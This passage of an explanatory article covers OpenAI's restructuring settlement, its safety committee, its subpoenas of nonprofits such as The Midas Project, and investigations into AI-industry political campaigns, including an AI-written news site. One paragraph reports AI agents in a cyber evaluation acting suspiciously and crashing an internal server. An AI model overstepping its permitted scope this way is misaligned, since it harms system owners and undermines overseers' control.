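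| Directors' financial conflicts | Most of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. The settlement does not require directors to publish their interests. |
| Profit caps | Gone. The nonprofit has a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. |
| Selling AGI | Allowed. The nonprofit has no special right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights no longer exclude it. |
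| The Charter | Kept as the company's principles, including the promise to stop competing. That promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not bind the company legally. |
| The nonprofit's operating agreement with the for-profit | The settlement does not require OpenAI to publish it. |

This was much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, which would have given it a smaller stake and no special powers. It was still worse in most respects than OpenAI's previous structure. The safety condition is the most valuable because the safety committee can stop a release even when the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

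Whether the nonprofit gained or lost money depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. It used to own around 2% of the company plus everything above the caps. Its new 26% stake is worth far more if OpenAI is very successful, but probably less if OpenAI earns the enormous sums the caps were designed for. Nobody outside the company can calculate the break-even point, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the number of extra shares. Not For Private Gain also warns that the extra shares reward speed. The nonprofit gets them only if the company grows quickly, yet the nonprofit's safety committee is supposed to be willing to slow the company down.

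An OpenAI employee pointed out to Johnston that the nonprofit's stake was worth nearly as much as Anthropic. Johnston replied that by OpenAI's own account it should be worth about three times as much as Anthropic, and that his objections went well beyond valuation. The exchange appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*.

Several conditions resemble what the campaigners had asked for, but the campaign may not have been the reason for them. Jennings's office says it had focused on putting the safety mission first, keeping the nonprofit in control and treating the nonprofit fairly since it began its review, ten months before the open letter. The office also hired its own lawyers and financial advisers. The Midas Project was one of many groups applying pressure, and nothing on the public record links a particular condition to its work.

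### A year under the new terms

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, predicted that the nonprofit's control would be "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's firing of Altman, though Altman's quick return tends to support Weissman's point.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed twenty of the terms. Its authors, who include Tyler Whitmer (not to be confused with Tyler Johnston), found no definite breach, even though they had opposed the restructuring from the start. They judged OpenAI compliant on five terms and presumed it compliant on eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. They rated three as potentially breached: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff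 and resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

The safety committee has used its powers at least occasionally. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back, but he did not say which models the committee had delayed or why.

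The Hugging Face attack in July was a harder test, and it is still unclear what the committee did. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. A committee overseeing safety should have known about these decisions and questioned them. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee the investigation.

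The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is close to the division of labour OpenAI proposed in December 2024, which the settlement was supposed to prevent.

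OpenAI did meet one deadline in the settlement, which gave it a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The *Report Card* dismisses this as the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. That is a fair criticism of the overlap, but Christiano is a more substantial choice than the settlement required. OpenAI also had to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due in late October and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September.

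The *Report Card* is less convincing when it accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission. Gioino confirms that OpenAI's latest tax filing drops the word "safely" from the mission statement. But the new wording, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, was already in the Charter and in the nonprofit's legal statement of purpose. OpenAI says its goal has not changed. The omission may make it harder to hold the boards accountable for safety, as a scholar quoted by Gioino argues, but the settlement now imposes a more specific duty than the word "safely" did.

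OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would bring in many more shareholders with an interest in profit. EyesOnOpenAI said in Fortune (2026) that it had asked the US securities regulator to make the company disclose the risks of being controlled by a charity. That control lasts only as long as the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, and under the California agreement the nonprofit's own board may give them up. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, but most of the directors who would decide also run the company's board.

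## Why did OpenAI subpoena the group, and what did the group do next?

In August 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring, OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed The Midas Project's documents. They did so through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the group had no part. In 2026, the group investigated who was funding the AI industry's political campaigns.

### Musk's case

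Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. He later sued, accusing Altman and Altman's deputy of turning it towards making money behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) asked the court to order Musk to stop his "continued attacks", which it said had culminated in a "fake takeover bid", his $97.4 billion offer for the company that February. The counterclaims gave OpenAI a reason to ask whether Musk was secretly paying for its other critics' campaigns, since that would be evidence of the harassment it alleged.

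During discovery, the stage before trial in a US lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other. Federal Rule 45 lets them subpoena outsiders too. A lawyer can issue the subpoena without a judge's approval, but must take reasonable steps to avoid placing an undue burden on the recipient. The recipient can object or ask a court to cancel the subpoena. Musk's own advisers once resisted a subpoena this way in a case over his takeover of Twitter, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware. They argued that the other side should get the information from the parties to the lawsuit. The nonprofits could make a similar argument, since OpenAI could ask Musk whom he had funded.

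### What OpenAI asked for

On the evening of 19 August, Johnston was travelling in California when his roommate in Oklahoma texted him that a man was at the door with legal documents. OpenAI had hired a process server from Smoking Gun Investigations. Johnston then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the group and one for him personally, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

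Some of the questions were about links to Musk or to Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Musk had reportedly tried to bring into his bid. But OpenAI also asked the group to name every source of its funding, with dates and amounts, and to hand over all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure, or any possible change to them.

Johnston said OpenAI was in effect demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public the group had spoken to about the restructuring. The Decoder describes the demand similarly. The group's files included confidential conversations with former OpenAI staff, which it had used for "The OpenAI Files", and private information about people who had signed the open letter.

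Johnston found a lawyer and compared notes with other recipients. He learned that lawyers considered the requests "unreasonable" and that he did not have to produce everything. He said he would have happily answered a question about Musk's money with "man I wish". The group's tax filing showed it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before, so Musk could not have given it much that year.

At least seven nonprofits disclosed that OpenAI had subpoenaed them. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, and Encode, which had worked on SB 53. OpenAI asked Encode for all its documents on that law. It reportedly asked another recipient, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation says it had told OpenAI months earlier that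 it had no relationship with Musk.

### OpenAI's defence

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in October, after Encode's Nathan Calvin described his own on X. Kwon said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that after Musk sued, several organisations had run campaigns backing his opposition to the restructuring, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project". He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode had also filed a brief supporting Musk in the case, which Kwon thought was strange for a safety organisation.

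Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step that assigned no fault and carried no penalty. He said that a recipient with no relevant documents could simply say so, and that requests for "all" documents were standard and the lawyers on each side then negotiate them down. He published the full subpoena to Johnston and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces these statements, though Mowshowitz is hostile to OpenAI and rejects nearly all of them.

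Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk well, but it fits the demand for a full list of funders less well. OpenAI had separately asked Encode about gifts that Musk or his affiliates made "directly or indirectly", which already covered money sent through an intermediary. A full list might have helped OpenAI recognise an intermediary, but it would mostly have added donors who had nothing to do with Musk.

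Kwon's broader aim of finding out who paid OpenAI's critics explains the list, but it isn't clear that OpenAI was entitled to know. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, argued that nobody has a general legal right to find out who funds their critics. He thought OpenAI's counterclaims entitled it to make only narrow, well-founded requests about Musk. Page had an interest in the dispute because he had worked with several recipients on the Not For Private Gain letter.

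Neither aim explains why OpenAI needed everything the group had about OpenAI's governance, or Encode's documents on SB 53. Other requests already covered the group's contacts with Musk, so the governance request mainly added its contacts with everyone else. Kwon may be right that lawyers usually start broad and negotiate, but a group with one employee has to pay for its side of the negotiation. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit a fight between large companies but was "really oppressive" when aimed at nonprofits.

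OpenAI also had little reason to suspect The Midas Project in particular. The group had not filed a brief in Musk's case, according to Page. It had begun by campaigning against Cognition, since criticised Musk's own AI company, xAI, and denied taking money from him. Kwon's posts gave no evidence that the group was secretly allied with Musk, though a secret ally could have done all this as cover.

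Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm the group with paperwork before the attorneys general decided on the restructuring. The breadth of the requests gives this some support. The timing is weaker evidence, because Kwon said in October that discovery had closed, which means OpenAI's lawyers had their own deadline to meet. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. That could explain the wording of the subpoenas, but not why Kwon defended them two months later.

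One of the critics, Joshua Achiam, was OpenAI's head of mission alignment at the time. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but he thought OpenAI must not do things that made it "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

### How the demands ended

No court appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. In a related part of the case, a magistrate judge had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's takeover bid, but reconsidered "having seen the scope of the discovery" it was attempting. By 29 August the judge had put that line of inquiry on hold, including any role Meta played in the bid (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). This weakened the argument for asking nonprofits about the bid, but not for asking whether Musk funded them.

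Calvin says that Encode objected in writing and that OpenAI never replied. Johnston still had not handed over all the documents when Field wrote in October. Discovery had closed by then, so the demand to his group seems to have lapsed.

The subpoenas still did some damage. Johnston said he tried to buy legal insurance and every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. Some insurers might have avoided a group that accuses rich companies of wrongdoing anyway, but the lack of insurance was a serious problem because the group's legal risks had already put off some funders. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars. In a later interview quoted by Landymore in Futurism, Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that such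 a valuable company had his address.

Musk lost his case on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported, and the judge accepted the verdict. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit company in 2019, according to the Daily Journal. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict does not settle The Midas Project's complaints about the restructuring. Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported.

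### Leading the Future

OpenAI wanted to know who was paying its critics. In 2026 the group's publication, *Model Republic*, looked into the funding of people who criticize AI regulation.

Several of its investigations led to people connected with Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 under Josh Vlasto, who had worked for prominent Democrats, and Zac Moffatt, chief executive of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, according to Fortune (2025).

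OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each. The super PAC's sister nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. OpenAI says it has funded neither organisation.

### The chip-export posts

The first investigation concerned a bill on AI chip sales, not Leading the Future. On 17 January 2026, Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, examined posts on X by twelve conservative accounts attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to US adversaries. The bill had received little attention until 15 January, the day after President Trump formally approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China. The accounts then began attacking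 it in strikingly similar words.

Two of the posts contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two misspelled "AI" with a small L in place of the capital I, which is hard to do without copying. Several presented the bill as the work of Democrats, although its sponsor and all its cosponsors were Republicans. These shared mistakes are good evidence of a common source. Some other similarities are weaker evidence. For example, eight accounts mentioned winning, losing or dominating the "AI race", but that phrase is common in American politics.

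The evidence that anyone paid for the posts is much weaker. Several of the accounts had apparently joined earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, and two had disclosed paid posts about a film it promoted. Nvidia stood to lose billions if the bill passed, and its chief executive publicly opposed it. But Model Republic conceded that it did not know whether Influenceable was involved, and that the talking points might have circulated among like-minded people. Laura Loomer, one of the influencers, has strongly denied taking money for her posts.

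Nvidia, Influenceable and nine of the accounts did not respond to the group's request for comment, but they had little time to do so. The group sent the request on a Friday night and published the next day.

A House committee passed the bill on 21 January despite the posts, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). A month later, in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston reported a similar burst of posts against a Florida bill on data centres. He noted that each burst took place within 27 hours, though that could easily be a coincidence.

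### The news site without reporters

In April 2026 Calvin forwarded Johnston an email from a Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for The Wire by Acutus and wanted comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen offered only written questions, and Johnston could find no trace of him. PauseAI recalls in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that Chen had contacted it too. Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming an editor or any writers.

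For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran all 94 Acutus articles through an AI detector, which classified only three as human work. Detectors make mistakes, but he found stronger evidence in the site's publicly visible code, which included a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". The site also exposed its editing records, in which 44 seconds typically passed between an article's first correction and its last. The site published 42 articles that its automated reviewer had marked as needing revision. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, had given Acutus his views believing that independent journalists produced it.

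So AI almost certainly wrote most of the site. The headline's other claim, that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it", was much harder to show. Johnston found only four posts on X linking to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, who runs the Republican PR firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or reposted two of them. Acutus had also quoted Hynes, and its articles often favoured Novus's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* had separately reported Targeted Victory's ties to Leading the Future.

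This is decent evidence that Novus was involved, but it does not show that Leading the Future paid for the site. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the links to OpenAI "not a smoking gun". Only about 15% of the articles were about AI, and others favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency, property groups and Republican Senate candidates. That mix looks more like the work of a PR firm with many clients.

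Leading the Future replied that it had not known about Acutus until the article appeared, but that a vendor seemed to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had dropped the vendor. This statement, quoted in the newsletter Obsolete, supports Johnston's inference that somebody working for the super PAC used Acutus. It doesn't establish that the super PAC ordered the articles, and it doesn't mention OpenAI.

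Johnston went too far when he wrote that OpenAI itself "now appears to be funding" such a site, because his evidence concerned a super PAC that OpenAI's president had supported. OpenAI distanced itself from Acutus, which had published nothing new by August, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026). One reader praised the investigation but thought *Model Republic* should also disclose its own funding sources, which is a reasonable request since it investigates other people's funding.

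### The anonymous accounts

Johnston had a personal stake in the next investigation. He had written in April that the same political network was targeting him through an anonymous X account. He and Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, later linked Build American AI to two accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" presented itself as one of them. Two weeks before an attack on Altman, John Doomer posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC had blamed inflammatory language for such attacks.

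In June, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind multiple anonymous accounts the two had exposed, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. This is the best confirmation any of the three investigations received, but it doesn't establish who at Build American AI knew about the posts or approved them.

The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* goes further and calls the posts false flags, meaning their writers wanted readers to blame real safety advocates. That is plausible, but the admission does not reveal the vendor's motive. The Tech Oversight Project, which co-published "The OpenAI Files", also says that Vlasto and Kwon amplified the network's content. Even if they did, they may not have known who was writing it.

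### OpenAI, Brockman and the super PAC

On 1 June OpenAI said that Brockman supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the super PAC nor had any insight into its operations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had given advice when the founders were setting it up, but the company said he was no longer involved.

But a month earlier, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his work and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the corporate funders "all have a say". A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI. Leamer should know who pays for his work, but he may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. It is well established that OpenAI's president funded the super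 PAC and that an OpenAI executive helped it get started, but whether OpenAI itself contributed money remains disputed.

The two organisations have also disagreed on policy. OpenAI suggested New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, as one possible model for federal rules, while Leading the Future spent millions opposing the politician who sponsored it. The super PAC later endorsed the act. OpenAI may have influenced that decision, but the super PAC may also have been responding to the same public pressure as OpenAI.

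Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million but will not give the second half, according to a New York Times report described in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). In June, Brockman had told colleagues on Slack that they had "no plans to donate more at this time", and that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting badly on OpenAI. *Model Republic* had contributed to that embarrassment, but so had other journalists. OpenAI employees had also confronted Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May.
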